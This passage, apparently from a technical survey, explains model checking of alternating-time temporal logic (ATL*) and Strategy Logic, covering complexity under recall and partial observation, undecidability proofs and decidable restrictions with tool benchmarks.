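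Belardinelli and colleagues prove that finite-trace ATL* is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so using finite traces doesn't reduce the worst-case complexity. It does help in practice, because the simple subset construction makes automata on finite words deterministic. Making automata on infinite words deterministic is complicated and has long been hard to implement efficiently.

### How the algorithms perform

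Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli implemented both versions in ATL\*AS, a tool they presented in October 2025. For finite traces, it has an explicit checker, which lists the states one by one, and a symbolic checker based on binary decision diagrams. For infinite traces, it builds and solves parity games symbolically.

The main test model has two agents who can each increment a shared counter or wait. In the first experiment, the goal was for one agent to get the counter to its maximum. The explicit checker ran for over 27 hours on the largest model it was given, which had nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic checker handled more than 3 million states in under an hour and a half. This goal needs no memory and its automaton is tiny, so the experiment measures only how well the tool handles large models.

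The second experiment fixed the model at about 1,000 states and lengthened the formula. The goal was a longer version of the robot's task, F p₁ ∧ X(F p₂ ∧ X(F p₃ ∧ …)), where pᵢ means that the counter equals i. Running time grew linearly up to n = 11 such conditions and exponentially from n = 12. At n = 19, all three programs that ATL\*AS uses to translate formulas into DFAs ran out of resources. The formula doesn't specify that the counter only goes up, so a deterministic automaton has to track which of the n values have already occurred. This takes at least 2ⁿ states, which is more than half a million for n = 19.

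On the same two tests, checking infinite traces was often several orders of magnitude slower. It was still far faster than the original method of Alur and colleagues, which represents each coalition strategy as an infinite tree of outcomes and tests whether a tree automaton accepts any of these trees. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also implemented the original method, which took 7 hours for a counter with only 11 values.

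The parity-game method was compared with MCMAS-SL[1G], a checker for a more expressive logic, because no other tool checks ATL* directly. In the benchmark, several processes compete for a resource, and each must be able to ensure that whenever it is waiting, it eventually stops waiting.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS (seconds) | MCMAS-SL[1G] (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
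| 3 | 21 | 1.63 | 3.96 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 | 234.25 | 74 |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 | 4,339.47 | 633 |
| 6 | 257 | 21.40 | 60,851.20 | about 2,840 |

With six processes, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and the older tool took almost 17 hours. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli report a speedup of up to four orders of magnitude, but they measured about three and a half. They attribute it to smaller automata, a newer algorithm for parity games and the simpler logic. The largest model has only 257 states, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how the infinite-trace method would handle large systems.

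They also modelled an attacker and two defenders on a network of five servers, and the finite-trace checker handled more than a million states in under an hour. They repeated the check with different budgets to find the smallest that lets the defenders guarantee a given server ends up uncompromised. It was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule defenders use to turn observations into suspicion. Real defenders see only part of the network, which the model imitates by allowing some actions only when suspicion is high enough. However, the modelled defenders' strategies can still depend on the full state, so real defenders could need a larger budget.

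### Naming strategies

ATL* has no names for strategies. Each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ says that a suitable strategy exists, and the formula cannot refer to that strategy again. This rules out notions such as Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. *Strategy Logic* treats strategies as values of variables. Malvone lists its additions to LTL: the quantifiers ∃x and ∀x over strategies, and the binding (a, x), which makes agent a follow strategy x. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ψ becomes

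∃x ∀y (robot, x)(porter, y) ψ.

If the robot wants ψ and the porter wants χ, an equilibrium exists when the following is true:

∃x ∃y [ (∃z (robot, z)(porter, y) ψ → (robot, x)(porter, y) ψ) ∧ (∃z (robot, x)(porter, z) χ → (robot, x)(porter, y) χ) ].

The first half means that if any strategy z achieves the robot's goal against y, then x does too. The second half is the same condition for the porter.

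With perfect recall, model checking Strategy Logic is *non-elementary*, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the running time. An inner formula can now depend on strategies chosen by outer quantifiers, so an algorithm can't evaluate it once per state and replace it with a label. *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2014) studies a related logic in which agents keep their earlier strategies when a formula introduces new ones. The complexity grows with the nesting of strategy quantifiers. With k nested quantifiers, model checking is complete for k-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by k stacked exponentials.

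Memory accounts for much of this complexity, since model checking Strategy Logic with memoryless strategies is only PSPACE-complete, even under partial observation. It is also PSPACE-complete with natural strategies. Restricting the formulas lowers the complexity too. The one-goal fragment, which MCMAS-SL[1G] checks, is more expressive than ATL* but has the same complexity, and a fragment with simple goals is more expressive than ATL but has the same complexity as ATL.

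### When finite memory is not enough

Finite memory can replace perfect recall for every ATL* goal, but not once goals include long-run averages. In August 2026, Najib published an extension of ATL* in which states have numerical weights and a coalition may have to guarantee a certain *mean payoff* in addition to its temporal goal. The mean payoff is the path's long-run average weight per step. If the running averages don't converge, the mean payoff is the lowest value they keep coming back to.

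One agent and two states are enough to separate the three kinds of strategy. State s has weight 0 and state u has weight 1, and the agent can stay or switch in either state. The agent must visit s infinitely often while keeping its mean payoff as high as possible.

- A memoryless strategy has to switch in both states, since otherwise the agent gets stuck in one of them. The mean payoff is 1/2.
- A finite-memory strategy can stay in u for longer. With two internal states, the agent can repeat s u u forever, for a mean payoff of 2/3. More memory brings the payoff as close to 1 as desired, but never to 1. A controller with m internal states eventually repeats a loop of at most 2m steps, and at least one of those steps is in s.
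- A perfect-recall strategy can make each stay longer than the last, with 2 steps in u after the first visit to s, 4 after the second, 8 after the third and so on. After ten rounds, the agent has spent 2,046 of 2,056 steps in u, and the mean payoff is exactly 1.

Najib proves that for a single payoff threshold, finite memory can guarantee every value strictly below the best that perfect recall can guarantee, so the two can differ only at that best value. However, finite memory may need many internal states to get close to it. In the two-state example, guaranteeing 1 − 1/b requires at least b/2 internal states, so a threshold of 0.999999 requires at least half a million.

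The strategies differ in what they can achieve, but adding one threshold doesn't make checking harder in the worst case. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete for finite memory and perfect recall, and PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies. With thresholds on several payoffs at once, it is still 2EXPTIME-complete for finite memory, but it is not known whether the problem is decidable for perfect recall.

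## Why does recall make checking undecidable when agents see only part of the state?

When agents see the full state, the members of a coalition can coordinate by each running a copy of the same automaton, because every copy reads the same input. If the members see different things, their copies can end up in different states. With perfect recall, this makes model checking undecidable for ATL* and even for plain ATL.

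### What an agent can tell apart

To model partial observation, we add an *indistinguishability relation* for each agent to the concurrent game structure. It is an equivalence relation on states, and s ∼ₐ s′ means agent a cannot tell s and s′ apart. The agent must have the same actions in both states, since otherwise it could tell them apart by its available actions.

Two histories look alike to an agent if they have the same length and their states look alike position by position. Agents therefore always know how many steps have passed, even if they have seen nothing else.

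A strategy is uniform if it picks the same action in all situations that look alike to the agent, where a situation is a state for a memoryless strategy and a history for a perfect-recall strategy. Each member of a coalition has its own indistinguishability relation, so one member's strategy may distinguish situations that another's cannot.

Suppose the robot starts in a lobby s, where the porter switches on a green lamp (leading to state g) or a red lamp (state r). The robot then enters a dark corridor, which is state c₁ after green and c₂ after red, and turns left or right. In c₁, left leads to a charging dock d and right to a dead end. In c₂, the directions are swapped. The robot can tell all states apart except c₁ and c₂.

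Without memory, the robot must turn the same way in both corridor states, and the porter can defeat either choice by picking the appropriate lamp. With recall, the robot can tell the histories s g c₁ and s r c₂ apart because the lamps looked different. "Left after green, right after red" is then a uniform strategy, and it always reaches the dock. The goal F d is a reachability goal, and memory never helps with such goals under full observation.

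Recall only preserves what the agent once saw. If the two lamps also looked alike to the robot, no strategy would guarantee F d.

The two kinds of observation and two kinds of strategy give four versions of ATL. Their usual labels use I for full information, i for partial ("imperfect") information, R for perfect recall and r for no recall. The last two columns give the complexity for explicit models, as summarised in Vester's *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013).

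| Observation | Strategies | Label | Can the robot enforce F d? | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | memoryless | Ir | yes | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| full | perfect recall | IR | yes | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| partial | memoryless | ir | no | Δ₂P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| partial | perfect recall | iR | yes | undecidable | undecidable |

One bit of memory is enough in the corridor, but no fixed amount is enough for every reachability goal. Vester gives a series of one-player games in which all states after the first look alike, and the player wins only by waiting exactly k rounds and then going. This takes a controller with k internal states. A smaller controller gets the same input each round, so it returns to an earlier internal state before it is time to go and repeats the same cycle from then on.

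### Guessing a memoryless strategy

The backward search from the full-observation case gives wrong answers here. Starting from d, it adds c₁ because left works there and c₂ because right works there, then adds g, r and s. It reports that the robot wins from the lobby, but its strategy uses different actions in c₁ and c₂, which look alike to the robot.

For memoryless strategies, the method used for memoryless ATL* still works. The algorithm guesses a strategy, deletes the transitions it rules out and checks the remaining paths, but it now guesses one action for each coalition member's observation instead of each state. Jamroga and Dix's *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete* (2006) describes this method for an ATL formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ with no ability formulas inside ψ, where an ordinary CTL model checker can check the remaining paths. The guess is no longer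 than the model and the check takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. If ability formulas are nested, the algorithm again evaluates them from the inside out. This takes a polynomial number of NP queries, with later queries depending on earlier answers, which Δ₂P allows.

Even a single question can be hard to check, as Jamroga and Dix show by turning a Boolean formula into a game. A refuter picks a clause, and a verifier picks a literal in that clause and declares its variable true or false. The verifier wins if this makes the literal true, and otherwise has to declare the variable again. All states in which the verifier declares the same variable look alike to it, so a uniform memoryless strategy has to give each variable one value. For (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃), the verifier can win by choosing x₁ in the first clause and x₂ in the second and declaring both true. The verifier can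 enforce a win exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

This particular game is hard only because a memoryless verifier cannot change its answer. Recall would make the game trivial, because the verifier could declare a variable true and, if that failed, declare it false the next time, and so win even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Schobbens proved in 2004 that the full problem is in Δ₂P and conjectured that it is complete for that class. Jamroga and Dix first claimed that it was only NP-complete, because they mishandled negation, and later proved Schobbens's conjecture. Their proof uses a list of Boolean formulas, each of which may depend on whether earlier ones are satisfiable. When a formula depends on an earlier one being unsatisfiable, the translation needs a negated ability formula. Without negation, model checking is NP-complete.

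### A Turing machine spread over many histories

With perfect recall, agents have infinitely many uniform strategies, so an algorithm can no longer guess one. They also have infinitely many strategies under full observation, but there the problem is decidable because algorithms can solve it without listing them. Under partial observation, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

Alur and colleagues announced this undecidability result when they introduced ATL, but they cited a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis and gave no proof. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, trace the result to work by Peterson, Reif and Azhar on multiplayer reachability games. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave the first direct proof for ATL in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is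 Undecidable*.

Dima and Ţiplea encode a Turing machine, which has a finite control whose head reads and writes one cell at a time on an endless tape. A *configuration* consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the control's state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts when started on an empty tape. For any given machine, they construct a model in which two agents can stay safe forever if and only if the machine never halts.

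The model has three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form the coalition, and agent 3 is the opponent. Agent 1 sees only whether a proposition p₁ is true, and agent 2 sees only whether p₂ is true. Agent 3 sees everything, but this makes no difference because the coalition's strategy has to work against whatever agent 3 does.

Agent 3's choices lay out the tape. Its first choice is between the tape's left border and a state x, the only state where p₁ is true. From x, it can create a tape cell or move to a state y, the only state where p₂ is true. From y, it can create a separator or go back to x. Once a play has reached the border, a cell or a separator, it stays at that place, and agent 3 has no more choices. If a play goes through x, y and x before agent 3 creates a cell, it is at the second cell of the tape.

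The coalition's view of such a play is very limited:

| Place | Steps at which agent 1 sees p₁ | Steps at which agent 2 sees p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| border | never | never |
| cell 1 | 1 | never |
| separator 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cell 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| separator 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |

Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator on its right. Agent 2 cannot tell a cell from the separator on its left, or cell 1 from the border. So every place looks like one neighbour to agent 1 and the other to agent 2, except the border, which has only one neighbour.

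Each play is at only one place, so no play contains the whole tape. The configuration is spread over all the histories of a given length, one for each place. For a machine that starts in control state q₀ on a blank cell, writes the letter a, moves right and enters q₁, the histories look like this:

| Steps played | Cell 1 | Separator 1 | Cell 2 | Separator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | blank, head in q₀ | empty | | |
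| 4 | a | "q₀ to q₁, right" | blank | |
| 5 | a | empty | blank, head in q₁ | empty |

The border never changes during these steps, and one further history of each length is still at x or y, where agent 3 can extend the tape. Each machine move takes two game steps, and the tape grows by one cell in that time, so the head never runs out of tape on the right.

In every state, all joint actions except the correct ones lead to an error state, the only state where the proposition ok is false. This forces the coalition to carry out the machine's move:

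1. In cell 1, where the head is, agent 1 must play the action "q₀ to q₁, right" while agent 2 idles. The cell then contains a, and the head is gone.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 1 from separator 1, so it plays the same action in separator 1, which stores the move.
3. In the next step, the only safe choice in separator 1 is for agent 2 to play the action that is stored there. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 1 from cell 2, so it plays the same action in cell 2, which receives the head in state q₁.

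A move to the left works the same way with the agents' roles exchanged. Agent 2 acts first and passes the move to the separator on the left, and agent 1 passes it on to the next cell.

The coalition cannot make the head appear in the wrong cell. To move the head into a cell from the left, agent 2 must play the same action in the separator before that cell, which leads to the error state unless the separator has stored that move. The separator stores a move only if agent 1 plays it there, and agent 1 must then also play it in the cell before the separator. That cell allows the move only if the head is there and the machine makes that move. A similar argument forces the starting configuration. Agent 2 must play a special start action at the border, and because it cannot tell the border from cell 1, it plays the same action in cell 1, which puts the head there in state q₀.

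If the machine has no next move, no action is safe in the cell that contains the head. (Moving left from cell 1 also counts as halting, because agent 2 would have to play that move at the border too, where it isn't safe.) So if the machine halts, every coalition strategy eventually reaches the error state in at least one outcome. If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 can succeed by counting the steps so far, simulating the machine up to the corresponding point, and using their observations to work out which action is due.

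The formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok

is thus true in the starting state exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check this one formula in every model would solve the halting problem. The agents' strategies are not exotic, since they only have to simulate a machine for a known number of steps. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the crucial ingredient is the way the two agents' observations interlock, so that information passes from one history to another.

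Three agents are therefore enough to make checking undecidable, as Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues also note for this formula in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (2017), but two are not. If the coalition contains every agent, it doesn't need to observe anything. The model is deterministic, so the agents can agree on a complete sequence of joint actions from the starting state and follow it by counting steps. Berthon and colleagues point out that in this case ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ only means that some path satisfies ψ. With two agents, the only other possibility is a coalition of one, which is also decidable.

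### One observer, or several who see the same

A single agent with perfect recall needs to know only the set of states the play could be in now, not its whole history. After each step, it finds the states that its action could have led to from any state in the old set, and keeps those that match its new observation.

In the corridor example, this set is {g} after the green lamp and then {c₁}, so the robot knows to turn left. If the lamps looked alike, the set would be {g, r} and then {c₁, c₂}, and neither turn would be safe in both c₁ and c₂. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. The agent always knows its current set, so the game on these sets has full observation and the earlier algorithms apply.

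The resulting model is exponentially larger. Alur and colleagues proved that ATL model checking with partial observation and perfect recall is EXPTIME-complete if every coalition has a single member, and EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed reachability formula. They used turn-based models and required agents to see the propositions in their own goals, because otherwise an agent would not know when it had reached its goal.

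In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) drop the requirement that agents see whether they have reached their goals. Histories that look the same to an agent may then reach the goal at different times, so it is not enough to track the set of possible states. Their algorithm also tracks which of these states the play could have reached without achieving the goal.

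Suppose the robot sees nothing at all in the original building, with its hall h, rooms a and b and waiting room w. It knows that it starts in b, it wants to visit a, and it turns left whenever it might be in the hall:

| Step | Possible states | Possible without having visited a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b |
| 1 | h, w | h, w |
| 2 | a, h | h |
| 3 | a, h, w | none |

The robot never knows that it is in a. But after three steps the last column is empty, so the robot must have been in a at some point. An automaton that tracks both sets can therefore decide whether the robot has a strategy for a goal it cannot observe.

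Past observations can also affect whether a nested ability formula is true. In c₁, a robot that has seen the green lamp knows how to reach the dock, but a robot placed there without having seen a lamp does not. Dima and colleagues therefore evaluate formulas at a point in a run and split each state q into pairs (q, S), where S is the set of states the coalition considers possible.

The same method works for larger coalitions if all members observe the same things. They then compute the same set of possible states, and since they have agreed on a joint strategy, they can act as one agent. The method also works if members see different things but pool their observations. In the logic of Dima and colleagues, a virtual supervisor receives every member's observations and tells each member only what to do.

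Pooling observations can change what agents can enforce, as this example shows. Alice and Bob each get a short or a long task at work, but they never both get a long one. After work, one of them has to collect their child from the nursery and the other has to go shopping. Whoever has a long task finishes too late for the supermarket. If they pool their observations, they can always manage both errands. If they don't, anyone with a short task has to go shopping in case the other has a long one, so when both tasks are short, both go shopping and nobody collects the child.

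Pooling makes model checking decidable, but it still takes a lot of computation. The algorithm may have to split the states again for each nested ability formula, and Belardinelli and colleagues list the problem as non-elementary.

Model checking remains undecidable under perfect recall even if the coalition's members act only on their *common knowledge*, which is what all of them know, what all of them know that all of them know, and so on. *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* shows this for strategies in which each agent must choose the same action wherever the coalition's common knowledge is the same. Common knowledge links histories through chains in which each history looks like the next to some member. These chains can grow without limit, as they do along the Turing machine's tape, so a finite set of possible states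 cannot record them.

The problem is therefore undecidable only when coalition members have perfect recall and their observations differ. Even this combination does not always make it undecidable. For instance, the problem is decidable if the members can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next.

### Why finite memory does not help

Vester shows that model checking under partial observation remains undecidable for three or more players even if strategies must use finite memory, as any real agent's must, so long as there is no fixed bound on the memory's size. The restriction to finite memory does change what coalitions can enforce under partial observation, but not under full observation, where finite memory is enough for every ATL* goal.

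His proof sketch also uses a Turing machine, but relies on the question of whether the machine ever repeats a configuration. That question is undecidable too, because one can make a machine that halts stay in its final configuration forever.

In Vester's game, players 1 and 2 wait until player 3 gives them a signal. Each then has to spell out a configuration of the machine, one symbol at a time. Player 3 can signal both players in the same round or signal player 2 one round after player 1, and neither knows when the other got the signal. The rules check three things:

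- If both get the signal after the first round, both must spell out the machine's starting configuration.
- If both get it after the same later round, they must spell out the same configuration.
- If player 2 gets it one round after player 1, player 2's configuration must be the one that follows player 1's.

Together these rules force both players to give the machine's n-th configuration if the signal comes after round n. Player 1 must give the first configuration after round 1, so player 2 must give the second after round 2, in case player 1 got the signal a round earlier. Player 1 must also give the second after round 2, in case they got the signal together. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

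With perfect recall the two players can always do this by simulating the machine. With finite memory, what a player spells out depends only on the controller's internal state when the signal arrives, because every observation after the signal is the same. A controller with k internal states can therefore produce at most k different configurations, so finite memory is enough exactly when the machine eventually repeats a configuration.

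So in these games, the coalition can always win with perfect recall, but whether it can win with finite memory is undecidable. An algorithm could try controllers with one internal state, then two, then three, and would eventually find a winning strategy if one existed. If none existed, it would search forever, unless the modeller had limited the memory in advance.

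## Which limits on recall or observation make checking possible again?

When coalition members remember everything but see different things, no algorithm can check every model. A verifier can still get answers by limiting what the agents remember, by restricting or changing what they observe, or by accepting that some checks end without a verdict. The first two approaches change the question, so their answers do not always settle whether the agents can enforce the goal when each acts on everything it has observed itself.

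### A fixed number of memory states

Vester fixes a number k in advance and allows each coalition member only strategies that a controller with k internal states can carry out. For k = 1, these are the memoryless strategies. Only finitely many controllers have a given size, so guessing a strategy works again. For a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ with no ability formulas inside ψ, the algorithm

1. guesses a controller for each member of A, as a table that gives an action and a next internal state for every internal state and observation;
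2. builds the product of the model and the controllers, where only the opponents still have choices;
3. checks that ψ holds on all paths that start in the actual state or in a state that some member of A cannot tell apart from it.

In the corridor example, the robot has to turn left after a green lamp and right after a red one, but the corridor states c₁ and c₂ look alike. A controller with two internal states, 0 and 1, is enough. It starts in 0, switches to 1 if the lamp is red, and turns left in 0 and right in 1. In the product, the robot can reach (c₁, 0) and (c₂, 1) but not (c₁, 1) or (c₂, 0), so every path leads to the dock.

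If the model has n states and the coalition has r members, the product has n · kʳ states. This number is polynomial in the input size because Vester treats the number of agents as fixed and measures k by its value, not by its number of digits. If k were measured by its digits, k = 1,000,000 would add only seven digits to the input, but the controller's table would need at least a million entries, too many to guess in polynomial time.

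With these conventions, model checking under partial observation is Δ₂P-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*, as it is for memoryless strategies. Under full observation, the bound lowers the complexity of ATL* from 2EXPTIME to PSPACE.

If a coalition can enforce a goal with k internal states, it can also do so with perfect recall, because agents with perfect recall can imitate any controller. A "no" only means that k internal states are too few. For a negated formula, a "yes" may not hold under perfect recall. For example, ¬⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F d ("the robot cannot make sure of reaching the dock") is true for k = 1 but false for every larger k, and therefore false under perfect recall. But if the real agents have only k internal states, both answers are correct for them, and the verifier doesn't need to consider perfect recall.

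### Agents ranked by what they see

Berthon and colleagues leave recall unlimited and restrict the models instead. A model has *hierarchical observation* if its agents can be ranked so that whenever one agent cannot tell two states apart, no agent ranked below it can either.

Such a ranking rules out the Turing machine construction, in which the two agents' confusions form a chain along the whole tape. In a ranking, the lower agent confuses all the situations that the higher one does, so a chain of confusions links only situations that the lower agent cannot tell apart.

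Suppose a dispatcher joins the robot, and the dock works only if the dispatcher switches it on while the robot is in the corridor. The dispatcher can tell whether the robot is in the lobby, at a lamp or in the corridor, but not which colour the lamp is or which of the two corridor states, c₁ or c₂, the robot is in. The porter sees everything, and the robot confuses only c₁ with c₂, so the ranking from most to least informed is porter, robot, dispatcher. The robot and the dispatcher can enforce F d together because only the robot needs to know the colour.

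Algorithms for games with such rankings already existed, but they handled one goal at a time. Berthon and colleagues prove a transfer theorem that extends them to all of ATL*, including nested formulas. Model checking ATL* with perfect recall is decidable for any class of models that meets two conditions:

- For every model in the class and every coalition, an algorithm can decide whether the coalition can enforce a given ω-regular goal. These are the goals that a finite automaton on infinite paths can recognise, and they include all LTL goals.
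- If a model is in the class, it stays in the class when play starts from any other state it can reach.

The algorithm again evaluates formulas from the inside out. For each ability formula, it solves one game from every reachable state. The second condition guarantees that the algorithm can solve all these games. The dispatcher's model meets this condition because starting the robot in c₁ instead of the lobby does not change which states the agents cannot tell apart.

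The algorithm can label states with the results because each ability formula starts a new history, and its strategy only has to succeed from the actual state. So ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F d counts as true in c₁ even if the robot has not seen the lamp, because turning left happens to work there. Vester's version requires the same turn to succeed in c₂ too, so the formula is false.

The ranking can also take memory into account. Suppose the dispatcher gets a camera that distinguishes c₁ from c₂ but still cannot see the lamp's colour. The robot and the dispatcher now each confuse two states that the other can tell apart, so observation is no longer hierarchical. But the robot remembers the lamp, so it always knows at least as much as the dispatcher. Berthon and colleagues show that this ranking by knowledge is enough for decidability.

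Model checking remains decidable even if the ranking differs between plays. For example, two guards might both see which gate a delivery arrives at, while only the guard at that gate sees what is in it. The theorem does not cover games in which the ranking may disappear for a while, even if it always returns. The known algorithm for those games works only if all agents can tell whether the goal has been met, and they generally cannot see the labels that stand for inner ability formulas.

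For models with a suitable ranking, both "yes" and "no" answer the original question exactly. But checking can take a very long time, because the problem is non-elementary even with hierarchical observation.

Berthon and colleagues also treat the version of ATL* in which agents keep their earlier strategies. Model checking for this version is decidable if the agents given strategies in inner formulas see at least as much as those given strategies in outer ones.

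### Coalitions that pool their observations

Dima and colleagues also keep perfect recall, but let a coalition's strategy depend on its members' combined observations. The Turing machine construction forces a coalition to simulate the machine by making it play the same action in two neighbouring places on the tape. The two agents' combined observations identify every place, so a coalition that pools them never has to play the same action in both.

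The coalition's virtual supervisor passes on instructions but not observations. If the members shared what they see, they would keep this knowledge after the coalition dissolved and could use it for later goals in other coalitions.

Pooling observations makes model checking decidable again because one set of possible states describes what the whole coalition knows, as it does for a single agent. In the example of Alice and Bob's errands, this set at first contains all three ways to assign the day's tasks, because even their pooled observations do not yet distinguish these assignments.

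To search for a strategy, the algorithm then builds a *tree automaton*, which accepts or rejects infinite trees instead of words. Each branch of a tree is a possible sequence of pooled observations, and each node contains the coalition's joint action. For an until goal, each node also records the set of possible states in which the goal is still unmet. The automaton accepts a tree if this set becomes empty on every branch. For a weak-until goal, it accepts a tree if no branch violates the goal. The coalition has a strategy exactly if the automaton accepts some tree, and a standard algorithm can decide whether it does. The proof covers ATL, and Dima and colleagues expected the method to extend to ATL*.

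A supervisor who instructs the members can enforce any goal that they could enforce by acting separately. So if the supervisor cannot enforce a goal, the members cannot either. But the supervisor may be able to enforce a goal that the separate members cannot, as Alice and Bob's errands show. A "yes" for the supervisor is therefore useful for real agents only if they can communicate at every step, and fast enough to act on what they learn.

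### A window on the recent past

*Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2022) uses *n-bounded recall* strategies, which choose each action based only on the last n states, as far as the agent can tell them apart. Strategies with a window of 1 are memoryless. The robot in the corridor needs a window of 2, which contains the lamp and the corridor state.

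Limiting a strategy to a window of n states is different from limiting it to n internal states. If the robot had to pass through 20 dark sections before the turn, it would need a window of 21, but a controller could still store the lamp's colour in one bit. Conversely, a strategy with a window of n may respond differently to every sequence of n states, so a controller may need a number of internal states exponential in n to imitate it.

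To check a formula for a given n, the algorithm builds a larger model whose states are the histories of length at most n. The pairs g c₁ and r c₂ then become separate states, which the robot can tell apart by their first element. A memoryless strategy in the new model is the same as an n-bounded strategy in the original one, so the earlier algorithm for memoryless strategies applies. If n is part of the input, the new model can be exponentially larger than the original, and the check takes exponential time. For any fixed n, the problem is Δ₂P-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*.

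One could increase n step by step and hope that the answer settles. With the usual two truth values, however, a "no" may turn into a "yes" at any later step, and negation turns this into the opposite problem. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore add a third value, "undefined". For a given n, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is

- true if A has an n-bounded strategy that guarantees ψ;
- false if the opponents have an n-bounded strategy that guarantees that ψ fails;
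- undefined otherwise.

For all ATL* formulas, including those with negation, both definite values remain correct for every larger window and for perfect recall. A strategy for a short window also works with a longer one, because the agent can ignore the additional states. If the opponents can guarantee that ψ fails, no strategy of the coalition can guarantee ψ, however much its members remember.

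In the corridor, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F d is undefined for n = 1. The robot has no memoryless strategy that always reaches the dock, and the porter cannot keep it away, because the robot might guess right. The formula is true for n = 2, so it is also true for perfect recall.

If the two lamps looked alike to the robot, the formula would be undefined for every n, because the robot could not guarantee success and the porter still could not guarantee failure. The procedure would therefore increase n forever, even though the answer to the original question is "no". Belardinelli and colleagues make the same point with the game of matching pennies, in which neither player can guarantee a win, whatever they remember.

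An extension of the model checker MCMAS implements the method, which was tested on a shell game. A shuffler visibly puts a ball under one of several shells, and the guesser has to wait m steps before naming a shell. The guesser needs a recall window of m + 1.

With 20 shells and 20 waiting steps, the tool returned "undefined" for windows up to 17 and "true" for a window of 21, the next size tested, which took 73 seconds. It could finish because only 8,821 histories can occur, out of more than 10⁶⁵ conceivable sequences of that length. With 30 shells and 24 waiting steps, it did not finish within an hour for windows of 21 or 25.

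The second test checked whether a coercer can spare exactly those voters who prove that they voted for a particular candidate. Voters can give the coercer proof of how they voted, and the coercer decides some steps later whether to punish them. With two voters and eight waiting steps, the tool returned "yes" after 463 seconds for a window of 9, and took 3,130 seconds for a window of 11. With three voters, it timed out for every window of 7 or more.

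### Parts of the model where agents see everything

*Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) combines two earlier methods by Ferrando and Malvone. The procedure searches for parts of the model where the agents in the formula can tell all states apart, because the full-observation algorithm can handle perfect recall there.

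The main example is a rover on Mars. Before the mission, a mechanic checks its arm, mast or wheels, and the rover cannot tell which, so three states look alike to it. If the mechanic approves the part, the rover can drive to a rock, photograph it and return. It needs memory because it has to do two different things in the same place, first take the picture and then drive back.

Whenever an agent in the formula cannot tell two states apart, the procedure makes two copies of the set of states and removes a different one of the two from each copy. It repeats this until no such pairs remain. For the rover, this gives three sub-models, each with one of the three checks. In the worst case, the number of sub-models grows exponentially with the size of the model.

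Each sub-model comes in two versions, which differ in what happens when a play leaves it:

- In the *negative* version, the play moves to a state where every proposition is false, and stays there. If the coalition can enforce its goal even so, it can also do so in the full model.
- In the *positive* version, the play moves to a state where every proposition is true, and stays there. If the coalition cannot enforce its goal even with this help, it cannot do so in the full model either.

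These rules work only for formulas without negated propositions, so the procedure first replaces each ¬p with a new proposition that is true exactly where p is false.

The procedure labels the states of the full model with the subformulas it has settled in the sub-models. It replaces any remaining ability operators with ordinary path quantifiers. If the formula is true even when each remaining operator means "on all paths", the answer is "yes". If it is false even when each means "on some path", the answer is "no".

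One of the rover formulas states that the rover and the mechanic together can reach a point from which the rover alone can take a picture and return. The sub-model in which the mechanic checks the wheels is enough to show this. The rover and the mechanic only have to keep the play in that part of the model.

Catta and colleagues state a theorem that both definite answers are correct, but their argument for "no" works only if the sub-model contains the starting state. Otherwise, the starting state never gets a label for the formula, and the published algorithm can return "no" when the correct answer is "yes". An implementation should therefore skip such sub-models before it returns "no".

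If no sub-model settles the formula, the procedure monitors an actual run of the system and checks whether the remaining temporal goals come true. This is a much weaker check, because a successful run shows only that all the agents together can achieve those goals. In one example, the formula states that the rover can ensure that its arm gets checked. The monitor reports success on a run in which the mechanic checks the arm, but the rover cannot enforce this because the mechanic could have chosen the wheels.

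Catta and colleagues tested how often the procedure succeeds without monitoring. They generated 10,000 models for each of several levels of partial observation, from agents that see everything to agents that see nothing. The models had 10 to 50 states and two to eight agents. The procedure reached a verdict on almost 80% of them, and the success rate hardly depended on how much the agents could see. But the models were random, apart from some with a structure similar to the rover's, so the rate may be quite different for real systems.

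They also compared the procedure with bounded recall on a voting model with two voters. The question this time was whether the voters together can avoid punishment, and the correct answer is "no".

| Waiting steps | Bounded recall, largest window 9 | Sub-models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.8 seconds | 3,294 seconds |
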